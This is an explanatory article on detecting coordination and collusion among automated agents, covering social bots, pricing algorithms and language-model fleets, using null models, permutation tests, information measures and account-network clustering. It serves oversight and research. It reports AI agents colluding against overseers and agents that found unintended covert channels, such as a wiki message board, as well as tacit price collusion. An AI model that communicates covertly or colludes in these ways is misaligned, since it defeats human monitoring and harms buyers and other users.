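# Detecting coordination among automated systems from their outputs

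## What separates coordinated systems from independent ones that act alike?

Coordination detection means judging from the outputs of several automated systems whether they act together or separately. Such a system, or agent, may be a scripted social media account, a program that sets prices or submits bids, or a language model that can use tools and work through a task in steps. An operator is the person or organisation that runs one or more agents. An outside observer records the agents' outputs (posts, prices, bids and answers) and when they appear. Some observers also have access to private logs, hidden reasoning or a model's inner workings, but most do not.

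Competition authorities look for cartels in bid and price data. Research on coordination among online accounts grew rapidly after 2018, when Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for groups that work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) covers 125 papers on the subject. The same question now arises for fleets of AI agents. In all these settings, coordination is hard to detect because similar outputs are common and quite different histories can produce them.

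### Five histories behind one pattern

Suppose twenty automated accounts on a shopping site post glowing reviews of the same kettle on the same afternoon, and most of them praise how quietly it boils.

The accounts may have faced the same task without any communication between the programs. In that case, each account belongs to a different buyer, the kettles arrived that morning, and the kettle really is quiet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a larger case in which one energy retailer trims its price and a large number of shopping agents, each working for its own customer, switch to that retailer at once.

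Independent accounts may also act alike because they run on the same model. For example, twenty strangers might ask one language model for a kettle review and get the same phrase about quiet boiling, because the model often produces it. Reid and colleagues use the term "model monoculture" for agents that share a base model, training history or prompt, and therefore share blind spots and errors. Researchers have begun to measure this resemblance.

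The kettle's maker may run all twenty accounts that appear to belong to separate buyers. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many.

The accounts could also belong to strangers and still influence one another through their public reviews. Each program reads the reviews already on the page, learns which ones shoppers mark as helpful, and writes something similar. Prices can move the same way. In an example from Reid and colleagues, sellers' pricing agents each learn that rivals match price cuts and often follow price rises, and prices settle well above the competitive level even though the sellers exchange no messages.

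Finally, the agents may have exchanged messages, or followed a plan that their operators agreed beforehand in a private channel.

Coordination means that agents' choices depend on one another through messages, a shared plan or convention, or mutual adjustment, and not only through common circumstances. Agents that write similar reviews are coordinated if they have a single operator, adjust to one another or exchange messages, but not if they only share a task and a model. Collusion is coordination that benefits its members at the expense of others or against the rules set for them. The kettle maker with twenty false identities colludes because it gains at shoppers' expense. A courier company whose delivery robots share a route plan coordinates them just as tightly, but they aren't colluding, because the plan harms no one and breaks no rules.

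A single operator running many accounts is hard to classify because there may be nobody else to coordinate with. Mannocci and colleagues point out that an analyst may treat each account in a group as an actor or the whole group as one actor. They quote a 1988 definition of coordination as the extra information processing that several connected actors need and a lone actor would not. A kettle maker who posts under twenty names from one script needs little of this extra processing. But a shopper takes the twenty names for twenty opinions, so it makes sense to count the identities as the agents and the maker's script as their shared plan.

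The other awkward case involves near-copies of one model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the hazards of interacting AI systems, describes how such an agent might reason in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The agent expects its opponent to make the same choice it does, so it cooperates. The pair seems uncoordinated, since neither player has sent or observed anything, but a customer could not tell two sellers who set prices this way from two who had colluded.

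### Dependence and its sources

Probability theory gives "acting alike" a more exact meaning. Let X be the output of one agent and Y the output of another.

- The *marginal distribution* gives the probabilities of one agent's outputs, viewed without the other: P(X = x).
- The *joint distribution* gives the probabilities of all combinations: P(X = x, Y = y).
- *Independence* means that knowing one output does not change the probabilities of the other: P(X = x, Y = y) = P(X = x) × P(Y = y).
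- *Conditional independence* means that the same holds once some circumstance C is known: P(X = x, Y = y | C) = P(X = x | C) × P(Y = y | C).
- A *common cause* is something that affects both agents and makes their outputs similar without contact between them: X ← C → Y.

Two agents' outputs can each have an ordinary marginal distribution while their joint distribution is very unusual. Suppose two reviewers each praise half the kettles they review and criticize the other half. Each record looks normal on its own, and only comparing them shows that the reviewers always praise the same half.

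In this notation, C can stand for the weather, a news story or a base model, but also for an operator's script. If twenty accounts take their lines from one script, their posts may well be independent of each other once the script is known, just as they might be if a heatwave had prompted them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes in a footnote that two decisions become correlated only if information has passed between the systems behind them, but that this may reflect a common cause or process as well as explicit communication. It adds that correlation alone does not show that the agents work together.

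The conclusion therefore depends heavily on what the observer includes in C. If C contains the circumstances that independent systems would share, such as the task, the day's news and perhaps the model, any remaining dependence between outputs needs another explanation. Omitting one of these circumstances can make independent systems look coordinated.

### Agreement without contact: 68% and 76%

If two agents each answer 80% of a long list of yes/no questions correctly, and their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the questions, because they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If an observer compares their answers to 1,000 questions and finds 76% agreement, that is 80 more matches than expected. Chance alone would usually move the count by about 15, so luck is not a serious explanation for the difference.

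Question difficulty can also explain the agreement, without any contact between the agents. Suppose both agents always get the easy half of the questions right, and each independently gets 60% of the hard half right. Each agent's overall score is still 80%. They agree on all of the easy questions and on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the hard ones, so they agree on 76% overall. Difficulty is a common cause of their answers, and given the difficulty, the two agents are independent.

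In general, if both agents have the same chance p of answering a given question correctly, and p varies from question to question, then agreement exceeds the simple prediction by twice the variance of p. Here p is either 1 or 0.6 and its variance is 0.04, so the surplus is 8 percentage points.

The same 76% agreement arises if all questions are equally hard and one agent copies the other's answer on a random quarter of them. The agents then agree on every copied answer and on 68% of the rest, and 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68 = 0.76. In both histories, the two agents are both right on 68% of the questions (matching the 0.68 above only by coincidence), both wrong on 8%, and split on 24%. An observer who has only these overall counts could not distinguish the histories even by collecting a million more answers. It would help to learn from other test-takers which questions are hard. If difficulty explains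 the surplus agreement, the agents will agree on all of the easy questions and 52% of the hard ones, whereas copying would produce no such difference.

### Where authors draw the line

Researchers and companies do not agree on what they are looking for, and some of their disagreements change the verdict on a given case.

The loosest definition comes from research on social media. In *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020) studied about 11 million tweets and defined coordination as "a latent, suspicious, or remarkable similarity between any number of users". They treat coordination as a matter of degree and don't require users to communicate with each other or cause harm. This definition is practical for someone who has only the tweets, but it equates coordination with the evidence for it. Twenty strangers using the same language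 model would count as coordinated if their posts were similar enough.

Platforms have focused more on deception and harm. Facebook's 2018 definition centred on misleading people, and its 2019 version centred on fake accounts. In 2021 the company added a category for networks of mostly authentic users who organise to break its policies and cause harm. TikTok's 2023 definition focused on deception again. Mannocci and colleagues attribute these changes to practical pressures rather than theory, which seems fair. Coordination, inauthenticity and harm do not always occur together. Activists coordinate openly under their own names, and a lone fake account deceives people without coordinating with anyone. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) reports that researchers have been good at detecting coordinated behaviour but have had only limited success in separating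 authentic from inauthentic coordination, or harmless from harmful.

Collusion traditionally means secret cooperation that harms someone else. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* finds no universal definition and, for AI systems, defines collusion as unwanted cooperation. Authors also distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they do not. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) requires secrecy, a breach of the designer's rules and harm to others, but it includes coordination that arises from shared incentives without direct communication.

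Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, define collusion without requiring secrecy or intention, on the grounds that the damage is the same without them and that machines may have no intentions. Under their definition, collusion occurs when every colluder gets a higher payoff and every victim a lower one than under some baseline way of behaving. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, object that this requires known payoffs for every agent, when it is unclear whether language models have consistent preferences at all. They also require communication, and would call agents that don't communicate "just coordinating or cooperating". They define communication broadly, to include messages through intermediaries and the observation of another agent's past actions.

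The dispute matters when two sellers use the same pricing model, neither model looks at the other's prices, and both charge more than competitive sellers would. The payoff definition counts this as collusion, with the buyers as victims, but Rose and colleagues do not, because nothing passed between the sellers. Their answer is better for an observer who wants to know whether systems act together, although buyers may reasonably care more about the price than about how it was set.

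Rose and colleagues would ideally add a causal condition that the harmful action would not happen without the communication. They leave it out of their working definition because checking it means rerunning events without the message, which an observer usually cannot do. They settle for requiring that communication and harmful action occur together, so their definition can include agents whose communication did not cause the harm.

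Some experimenters use a scale to allow for uncertainty. In *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of language-model agents, a judge rates the agents' shared message board from 0 to 5. A score of 2 means mild coordination "that could be normal cooperation", a 3 means clear coordination consistent with collusion, and a 4 requires explicit coalition-building or secrecy. The distinction between cooperation and collusion matters when setting penalties. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) warn in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that heavy penalties on every form of coordination would also suppress cooperation that helps the system as a whole.

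### Who needs the answer, and what each can see

Developers who run fleets of agents can see the most evidence of whether those agents are coordinating. They can keep the messages, tool calls and written reasoning, though agents may produce all this faster than people can read it. Developers need to detect coordination because many safety methods, such as having one model check another's work, assume that AI systems will not cooperate against their overseers. That assumption can fail. According to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*, OpenAI reported in August 2026 that agents meant to work independently had found unintended ways to communicate. Models that act alike without coordinating are also a concern. If a checking model makes the same mistakes as the model it checks, the check is of little use, even if the two have never communicated.

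Platforms and marketplaces have data on many operators, so they can detect when a dozen nominally separate sellers raise prices in step, a pattern that Reid and colleagues say no single participant can observe. They usually cannot see what happens inside each agent, because every company keeps its own logs. Reid and colleagues therefore propose shared rules that would require companies to hand over monitoring data.

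Competition authorities start by examining bids and prices. Idowu and colleagues describe how regulators of wholesale electricity markets screen for signs such as unusually compressed prices or generators that withhold capacity together, and then audit the cases that stand out. Authorities can also encourage insiders to report collusion by waiving their fines. The truck manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel. The law may not cover every form of collusion between AI systems, particularly when the agents never communicated.

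Outside researchers usually have the least evidence. One group found some 18,000 posts on an old German wiki and believed OpenAI's agents had written them. The group could read the posts, but collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* acknowledges that the agents' reasoning stayed inside the company.

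## How is observed behaviour tested against independence?

An observer who sees only posts, prices or answers can test for coordination by comparing them with a *null model*, which describes what the data would look like if the agents were not coordinated. If the null model would hardly ever produce data like the real ones, the observer rejects it. The arithmetic is usually easy, and most mistakes come from a null model that leaves out an ordinary cause of similar behaviour, such as shared office hours.

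### Building a test

Suppose an observer suspects that two accounts share an operator. There are five things to settle.

- *The trace* is the part of the record to compare. Here it is the minutes in which each account posts, but it could be links, wording, prices or wrong answers.
- *The statistic* is a single number that should be larger when the agents coordinate, such as the count of minutes in which both accounts post.
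- *The null model* fixes what the accounts would do if each acted on its own, including any habits they happen to share.
- *The distribution under the null model* shows how much the statistic would vary by chance. It comes from a formula or from many simulated datasets.
- *The threshold* is the point at which the observer stops believing in chance. Many researchers set it at 5%.

The *p-value* is the probability that the null model gives a result at least as extreme as the observed one. A p-value of 0.01 means that independent accounts, as the null model describes them, would share at least this many minutes about once in a hundred cases. It does not mean that the accounts have a 1% chance of being independent. An observer who checks thousands of pairs will find many with p-values this low by chance.

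The observer should choose the statistic without looking at the data it will test. Harris (2020) states this rule for his own test in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*. If an observer notices that two accounts both misspelt "kettle" on Tuesday, then testing whether they share misspellings on Tuesday tells the observer nothing new.

### Twelve shared minutes

Each of the two accounts is active in 60 of a day's 1,440 minutes, and in 12 of those minutes both are active. The simplest null model scatters each account's 60 minutes at random over the whole day. The chance that both are active in a given minute is then (60/1,440)², so the expected number of shared minutes is

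1,440 × (60/1,440)² = 2.5.

For rare coincidences like these, the Poisson distribution is a good first approximation. If the expected count is λ, it gives the probability of exactly k coincidences as e^(−λ) λ^k / k!. Adding up the terms from k = 12 onwards with λ = 2.5 gives about 1 in 80,000. An exact count, with both totals fixed at 60, gives about 1 in 370,000, and both probabilities are small enough to look like proof against independence.

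Now suppose both accounts are active only in the same six hours. Their activity could then coincide in only 360 minutes, and the expected number of coincidences is 60 × 60 / 360 = 10. The probability of 12 or more is about 0.30, so the result is ordinary.

The first calculation correctly rejected the hypothesis that the two accounts scatter their posts independently over 24 hours. But a shared time zone is enough to make that hypothesis false. The six hours may instead be the shift of one operator who runs both accounts. The second null model does not count the shared hours as evidence of coordination, so it cannot detect coordination that consists of keeping the same hours.

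A p-value of 0.30 does not show that the accounts are independent either. A pair that deliberately posted together twice a day would look much like an independent pair on any one day. If the pair averaged 12 shared minutes a day for thirty days, the total would be 360 against an expected 300. Independent accounts would reach a total that high less than once in a thousand tries, provided that the days are independent of each other.

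### Permutation tests

Observers rarely have a formula that fits real behaviour. A permutation test builds the null distribution out of the data instead.

1. Calculate the statistic t from the real records.
2. Leave one account's record alone and rearrange the other's, so that any link between the two disappears.
3. Calculate the statistic again from the rearranged data.
4. Repeat the last two steps B times, often 200 or 1,000.
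5. Find how often the rearranged data matched or beat the real data:

p = (1 + number of rearrangements with a statistic ≥ t) / (B + 1).

The added 1 counts the real arrangement among the possible ones. With 200 rearrangements and a threshold of 0.05, the observer flags a pair if at most 9 of them reach t, so the true error rate is 10/201, or 4.98%. The software library *infomeasure-rs* (2026) instead counts only values strictly above t and divides by B. It can therefore return a p-value of zero, which means only that no rearrangement gave a value above t.

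The test is sound if, under the null model, every rearrangement was as likely as the order that occurred. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) explains that the error rate is then exactly right for any statistic, but that it can be badly wrong if successive observations depend on one another. Real posts come in bursts. Two bursty accounts overlap heavily if their bursts coincide and not at all if they don't. A full shuffle breaks the bursts into scattered minutes that nearly always overlap a little. The real overlaps therefore vary more than the shuffled ones, so too many independent pairs exceed the threshold.

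Harris simulated pairs of independent records, each 300 steps long, that tended to stay in one state for a while before switching. A standard test that treats every step as a fresh observation usually rejected independence. His alternative slides one record against the other, by up to 19 steps in each direction, and declares a link only if the true alignment gives the highest of the 39 values. Harris proves that the false alarm rate is at most 1 in 20, whatever statistic is used to compare the records, as long as one of them is *stationary* (its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time). This limit is higher than the 1 in 39 that one might expect from the number of values. In simulations, the test raised 10 false alarms in 1,000 runs and found a real link in 869 out of 1,000.

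Physicists use the same method to decide whether two gravitational-wave detectors have picked up the same event or unrelated local noise. Liang, Dyson and colleagues (2025), in *False positive control in time series coincidence detection*, prove that shifting one detector's record in time relative to the other's controls false positives, again for stationary records. They also distinguish between testing whether a particular burst of simultaneous activity was more than chance and testing whether two streams are linked over the whole period. These two questions are easy to confuse in work on online accounts.

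There are many ways to rearrange a record, and each makes a different null model.

| Rearrangement | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle every minute of one record | How often the account acts | Bursts, daily rhythm, trends and any link to the other account |
| Cut one record into blocks and shuffle the blocks | The order inside each block, so most short bursts | Longer rhythms, trends and the link |
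| Slide one record along and wrap the end round to the start (circular shift) | Nearly all of the record's own order | Its alignment with the clock and with the other account |
| Shuffle only within fixed blocks of time | How much activity falls in each block, so daily rhythm and slow trends | The order inside each block and any link finer than a block |
| Swap outputs among agents within each round | The set of outputs in each round | Which agent produced which output, so any stable roles |

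For the pair active in the same six hours, a full shuffle gives an average of 2.5 shared minutes. A circular shift over the single day gives the same average, because it moves one account's working hours into the other's night. Shuffling only within the six hours gives the appropriate average of 10. With a month of data, an observer could also slide one record by whole days, which keeps each account's daily rhythm and tests whether the two do the same thing on the same day.

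### Agents that learn

Learning agents cause a similar problem because their behaviour changes as they train. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) trained programs that learn by trial and error in a social dilemma and a coordination game. They then paired agents from separate runs. These agents had never interacted, so any link that a test reported between them was false.

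Each agent began by choosing at random and explored less as training went on, so its choices drifted. A full shuffle removed the drift from one record but left it in the other, which made the real pair look more predictable than the shuffled pairs. With the threshold at 5%, the test flagged all 2,000 pairs in the social dilemma and 99.95% in the coordination game. A circular shift did little better (100% and 98.2%) because it kept the drift but lined up one agent's early, random period with the other's later, settled one. Giving every agent its own rate of change would not help, because any two records that both drift can produce the effect.

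Shuffling within blocks of training time lowered the false-positive rates to 5.25% and 5.50%. Papadopoulos and Psannis also added artificial links of known strength to the records, and the test found 82.5% of them at one moderate strength, so its low false-positive rates were not simply due to an inability to detect links. The false-positive rate rose to 9.8% when the social dilemma had four learners instead of one. The test also tended to miss influence that built up slowly, because such influence looks like the drift that the shuffle preserves.

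### Residual correlation

Sometimes the observer can measure the shared circumstance. For example, two sellers buy from the same wholesaler, and their prices follow the wholesale cost. The observer can subtract the part of each price explained by that cost and see whether the remainders still move together.

1. Predict each agent's output from public information, with a model fitted separately to each agent.
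2. Subtract the prediction from the output. What is left is the *residual*.
3. Correlate the two agents' residuals r and s, which have an average of zero: ρ = Σ r_t s_t / √(Σ r_t² × Σ s_t²).
4. Compare ρ with its distribution under a suitable rearrangement of the residuals.

Suppose the wholesale cost contributes a variance of 9 to each seller's price and the seller's own decisions contribute a variance of 1. If those decisions are independent, the prices have a correlation of 9/10 = 0.90. If the sellers coordinate and their decisions have a correlation of 0.5, the prices have a correlation of 9.5/10 = 0.95. It would be hard to base an accusation on that difference. The residuals, which are what remains of the prices after removing the effect of the wholesale cost, have correlations of 0 and 0.5, which are easy to tell apart with a hundred days of prices.

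This works only as well as the prediction. Suppose the observer uses a published cost index that captures 8 of the 9 units of variance in shared cost. Each residual then contains 1 unit of shared cost and 1 unit of the seller's own decisions, so the residuals of two independent sellers have a correlation of 0.5. Harris notes more generally that a poor model of either record can leave enough structure in the residuals to cause false alarms, and that some kinds of data, such as categorical data, may have no good method of subtraction.

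An analyst can also subtract too much. In one of the games Papadopoulos and Psannis used, agents saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round. The agents influenced each other through that public number, so an analyst who treated it as a background circumstance would have removed the influence too.

A null model can come from economic theory instead of a forecast. Hespanhol and Aswani (2020), in *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments*, consider a regulator who sees two sellers' prices and outside shocks to demand, but not the sellers' demand functions. The regulator looks for the demand functions that bring the observed prices as close as possible to a competitive equilibrium, where neither seller could gain by changing its price alone. If the sellers compete imperfectly, the gaps that remain each day should usually be small and occasionally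 large, following a distribution of a known type. The test statistic is the greatest distance between the cumulative distribution of these gaps and that of the best-fitting distribution of the expected type. The regulator rejects competition if the distance exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of observations. Allowing for imperfect play should reduce false accusations against sellers who merely make mistakes. But the alternative hypothesis includes any departure from the null model, so a rejection could mean collusion or just a bad model of competition.

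### Mutual information and transfer entropy

Correlation measures how well a straight line describes a relationship. An agent that bids high whenever its rival bids either very high or very low could have a correlation of zero with that rival and still depend on it completely. *Mutual information* picks up dependence of any shape between two outputs:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ],

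where the sum runs over all combinations of outputs. The fraction compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur under independence. The result is in bits, and one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. It is zero if X and Y are independent and positive otherwise.

For the two accounts with 12 shared minutes, mutual information over the whole day is about 0.011 bits per minute, compared with a maximum of 0.25 if they always posted together. *Conditional mutual information*, written I(X; Y | C), measures the mutual information that remains once C is known. If C indicates whether the minute falls in the common six hours, about 0.0003 bits remain.

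Mutual information is symmetrical, so it does not show which agent follows the other. An observer who compares only outputs from the same minute will also miss a response that comes an hour later. Estimates of mutual information are too high in small samples, because chance always produces some pattern. Two independent agents will therefore nearly always score above zero, and only a comparison with rearranged data shows whether the score is higher than chance would produce.

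*Transfer entropy* adds time and direction. It measures how much Y's present output helps to predict X's next output for someone who already knows X's present one:

T(Y→X) = I(X_{t+1}; Y_t | X_t) = Σ P(x_{t+1}, x_t, y_t) log₂ [ P(x_{t+1} | x_t, y_t) / P(x_{t+1} | x_t) ].

If one account posts at random moments and a second always posts a minute later, transfer entropy is high from the first to the second and zero in the other direction.

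Transfer entropy can miss coordination. If both accounts follow the same random timetable and post in the same minutes, neither account's past helps to predict the next post, so transfer entropy is zero in both directions, even though mutual information is as high as it can be. The one-step formula also misses slower responses, and it can indicate influence where there is none. If a news feed reaches one account a minute before the other, the first will seem to lead the second. Papadopoulos and Psannis complain that researchers routinely describe transfer entropy as a measure of causality, although shared drivers can produce it.

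### Redundancy and synergy

Both measures can fail when three or more agents coordinate. Suppose three accounts vote on reviews. The first two each toss a fair coin, and the third votes "helpful" exactly when the first two disagree (a rule called *exclusive-or*). The votes of any two accounts are independent, so every pairwise mutual information is zero. But the first two votes determine the third, so only four of the eight possible combinations ever occur, those with an even number of "helpful" votes.

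Together, the first two accounts provide one bit of information about the third, but neither provides any alone. This is *synergy*, information present only in the combination. The opposite is *redundancy*, where several agents carry the same information. If all three accounts copy one script, either of the first two is enough to predict the third, and the other adds nothing.

Most real systems mix the two. *Partial information decomposition* splits what two sources tell about a target Y into four parts:

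I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

The data supply only three quantities: the information from X₁, from X₂ and from both together. Since there are four unknowns, the analyst has to define one of them, usually the redundancy, and researchers disagree about how to define it.

The choice of method can change the measured synergy even in tiny systems. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) gives an example in which Y happens only if both X₁ and X₂ do, and the two inputs are independent coin tosses. Together, the inputs carry 0.811 bits about Y. One method defines synergy as the most that can be revealed about Y without revealing anything about either input alone. The best way to do this is to reveal only whether the inputs differ, which gives a synergy of 0.311 bits. Another common definition takes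 redundancy to be the smaller of the two inputs' separate contributions. Each input contributes 0.311 bits, all of which counts as redundant, leaving 0.5 bits of synergy.

The number of parts also grows very quickly with the number of agents, and a full decomposition becomes impractical at about six agents. Researchers analyse pairs and triplets instead, but this would miss a rule like exclusive-or that linked ten agents, because any nine of them would look independent.

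### Riedl's guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) is the most direct attempt to apply these measures to language models. Riedl asks when a group of agents is more than a collection of individuals. In his game, each agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot see each other's guesses and don't know how many players there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

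Identical agents can get stuck when their guesses must add up to a target. Suppose ten agents must reach a total of 137, and each searches by halving the remaining range. They all guess 25, for a total of 250, and are told "too high". They all guess 12 and are told "too low". Eventually they all guess 13 (total 130, too low) and then 14 (total 140, too high), and no number is left to try. They could reach 137 if seven guessed 14 and three guessed 13, but then they would have to behave differently from each other.

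Preliminary runs showed that the game was harder for larger groups, so Riedl used groups of ten for the main experiment. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and each of the three conditions had 200 groups.

- *Plain* agents received the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range.
- *Persona* agents also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music.
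- Agents in the third condition received a character and an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them. Riedl calls this the theory-of-mind condition, after the psychologists' term for reasoning about other minds.

Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess to make the guesses comparable. He then sorted the results into high and low, because the games were too short for finer categories, and applied three information measures.

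The first, "emergence capacity", is the synergy between two agents' present guesses as predictors of their joint next guesses, taken as the median over all pairs in the group. The second asks whether the group's total error V predicts its own next value better than the individual guesses X₁ to X₁₀ do, when the analyst adds up their separate contributions:

I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}).

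A positive value suggests synergy, but a negative value is inconclusive because the sum counts redundant information several times. The third measures how well three agents together predict the group's next error, and whether they predict it better than the best pair among them.

Riedl compared the original data with two rearranged versions. One swapped guesses among the agents within a round, which broke up stable roles, and the other rearranged the rounds in blocks of two, which broke up longer patterns in time. He also fitted statistical models to see whether some agents consistently guessed higher than others and whether agents changed their guesses at different speeds.

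| Measure | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pair synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Group error predicts itself better than the sum of its parts (p-value) | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Triplets predict the next group error (p-value) | 0.97 | 0.85 | < 0.001 |
| Pair synergy beyond simulated independent searchers, with three categories of guess (p-value) | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.025 |

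Riedl concludes that all three conditions show a capacity for emergence, but that only the instruction to think about others turned the agents into a goal-directed group. Agents with personas differed from each other more consistently than plain agents, and the instruction increased these differences further. Even so, triplets in the theory-of-mind condition predicted no better than their best pair, which Riedl takes as a sign that agents were aligning with the common feedback rather than forming complicated three-way arrangements.

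The prompts changed the patterns of dependence but did not significantly change how often the groups won. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, although groups with both did better (p = 0.014). There was borderline evidence that the theory-of-mind prompt helped by raising synergy (p = 0.053).

Some of the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks from the smallest p-values. On the group-error measure, only about 3.5% of groups were significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. The overall result combines all 600 p-values, and the combined p-value can be tiny if many of them are moderately low or a few are extremely low. This result supports a slight tendency across groups, but it would not let an observer identify a particular coordinated group.

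The comparison data were made by rearranging the rounds in time. According to the main text, this breaks the alignment between agents, but according to the appendix, each block of rounds is moved for all the agents together, which would leave their alignment within a round intact. A score above that null model shows that the order of the rounds matters. But the order would also matter for ten independent searchers who all reacted to the same "too high" feedback.

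Riedl anticipated this and simulated agents that search by halving and ignore each other. After he subtracted their behaviour, the group-error measure stayed positive overall. When he sorted guesses into three categories instead of two, only the theory-of-mind groups still showed pair synergy (last row of the table). But when he kept the three categories and subtracted a straight-line trend instead, the theory-of-mind groups failed the test (p = 0.99) and the other two conditions passed. He attributes the failure to sparse data and may be right, but a finding that reverses when the subtraction method changes is not yet secure. Real models' answers also vary from one call to the next, so simulating independent but noisy searchers would be a harder test.

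He repeated the experiment with four other models from 2024 and 2025. Groups built on the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, won at most 14% of games, and most of them swung between too high and too low. Groups built on the other three models, which were more capable, won between 51% and 75%, and the group-error measure gave mixed results for them. All of this comes from one game, in which a group that wins quickly leaves less data to analyse.

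The game shows how agents can coordinate without messages. Within a round, each agent knows only its own past guesses and the past feedback, so the ten guesses are independent once those are given. Over several rounds, however, the agents can adjust to one another, because every guess affects the total, the total affects the feedback, and the feedback affects everyone's next guess.

### Emergence as a standard of evidence

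In their October 2026 paper, Riedl and Rosas want such measures to become the standard for claims that an AI system is more than the sum of its parts. They object that researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" for everything from teamwork between agents to interactions inside a neural network, which makes the claims hard to compare or dispute. They would call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. Their main example from groups of agents is Riedl's own experiment, so the paper does not independently confirm that result.

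Much of their practical advice would improve any test for coordination. Researchers should state what their null model preserves and destroys, and rule out shared cues and small-sample error. They should try their methods on artificial systems with known answers, such as copying and exclusive-or, and should not draw causal conclusions from observed synergy alone. Riedl and Rosas accept that simpler measures are often useful and that exact decomposition suits only small systems, but reply that simpler measures do not separate redundancy from synergy, and that the distinction is needed to say what a claim of emergence means.

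As a test for coordination, though, the proposed criterion would produce both false negatives and false positives. Twenty accounts that post from one script are coordinated, but their outputs are redundant and may contain no synergy. Synergy can also come from the rules of the task. If a website rewards two strangers whenever their independent votes differ, neither vote predicts the reward alone but together they determine it, so the votes carry a full bit of synergy about the reward without any coordination.

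## How are coordinated accounts found on online platforms?

Most researchers who look for coordinated accounts build a network linking accounts that behaved alike, then search it for tightly linked groups.

### From shared links to a group of accounts

The network methods that Mannocci and colleagues survey differ in detail but follow much the same steps.

1. Choose the accounts to study. These are often the most active ones, because a small share of users produces most of the posts.
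2. Record which account used which link, hashtag, image or text, and when.
3. Give rare items more weight than popular ones.
4. Compute a similarity for every pair of accounts.
5. Keep the strong links and discard the rest.
6. Find clusters, which are groups of accounts with stronger links to each other than to outsiders.

Two accounts can have a strong link even if neither has ever followed or replied to the other, so the method can find groups whose members hide their connection.

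Suppose an analyst records the web links that 1,024 accounts posted in one day. Of these accounts, 512 shared the same news story and 256 shared the same cooking video. Only four accounts shared each of the other links.

| Account | Links it shared |
|---|---|
| Ana | News story, kettle blog 1, kettle blog 2 |
| Ben | Cooking video, kettle blog 1, kettle blog 2 |
| Cleo | News story, cooking video, a chess page |
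| Dov | News story, cooking video, a gardening page |

A common weight for an item is the logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that used the item. With logarithms to base 2, the news story has a weight of log₂(1,024/512) = 1, the video has a weight of 2 and each rare link has a weight of 8. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine:

similarity = Σ w² over shared items / √(Σ w² over one account's items × Σ w² over the other's).

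For Ana and Ben, this is (64 + 64) / √(129 × 132) = 0.98.

| Pair | Similarity if all links count equally | Similarity with rare links weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Cleo and Dov | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Ben and Cleo, Ben and Dov | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Ana and Cleo, Ana and Dov | 0.33 | 0.01 |

Without weights, Cleo and Dov look exactly as similar as Ana and Ben, even though the only items Cleo and Dov have in common are ones everyone else was sharing. Most studies in the survey still count shared items without weighting them.

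With weights and a cut-off of 0.5, only the link between Ana and Ben remains, and the analyst reports one cluster of two accounts. Ana and Ben may still have never heard of each other and just read the same newsletter about kitchen equipment. The weights account for how popular an item is among all users, but not for a narrow interest that a few of them share.

Cosine similarity can also mislead when accounts have little activity, so analysts often exclude such accounts. If two accounts had each posted only one link, to the news story, their similarity would be 1, however many other people had posted it. *Towards Detecting Inauthentic Coordination in Twitter Likes Data* (Jahn and Rendsvig, 2023) describes an influential early version of the pipeline, in which Pacheco and colleagues studied retweets (posts that users pass on to their own followers). They dropped accounts with fewer than ten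 retweets, gave less weight to popular tweets and kept only the strongest 0.5% of links between accounts.

### The cut-off and the time window

In the example, any cut-off between 0.08 and 0.98 gives the same answer. Lowering it to 0.05 makes Cleo and Dov a second suspicious pair. At 0.03, Ben's weak links to both of them also pass the cut-off, and all four accounts merge into one group.

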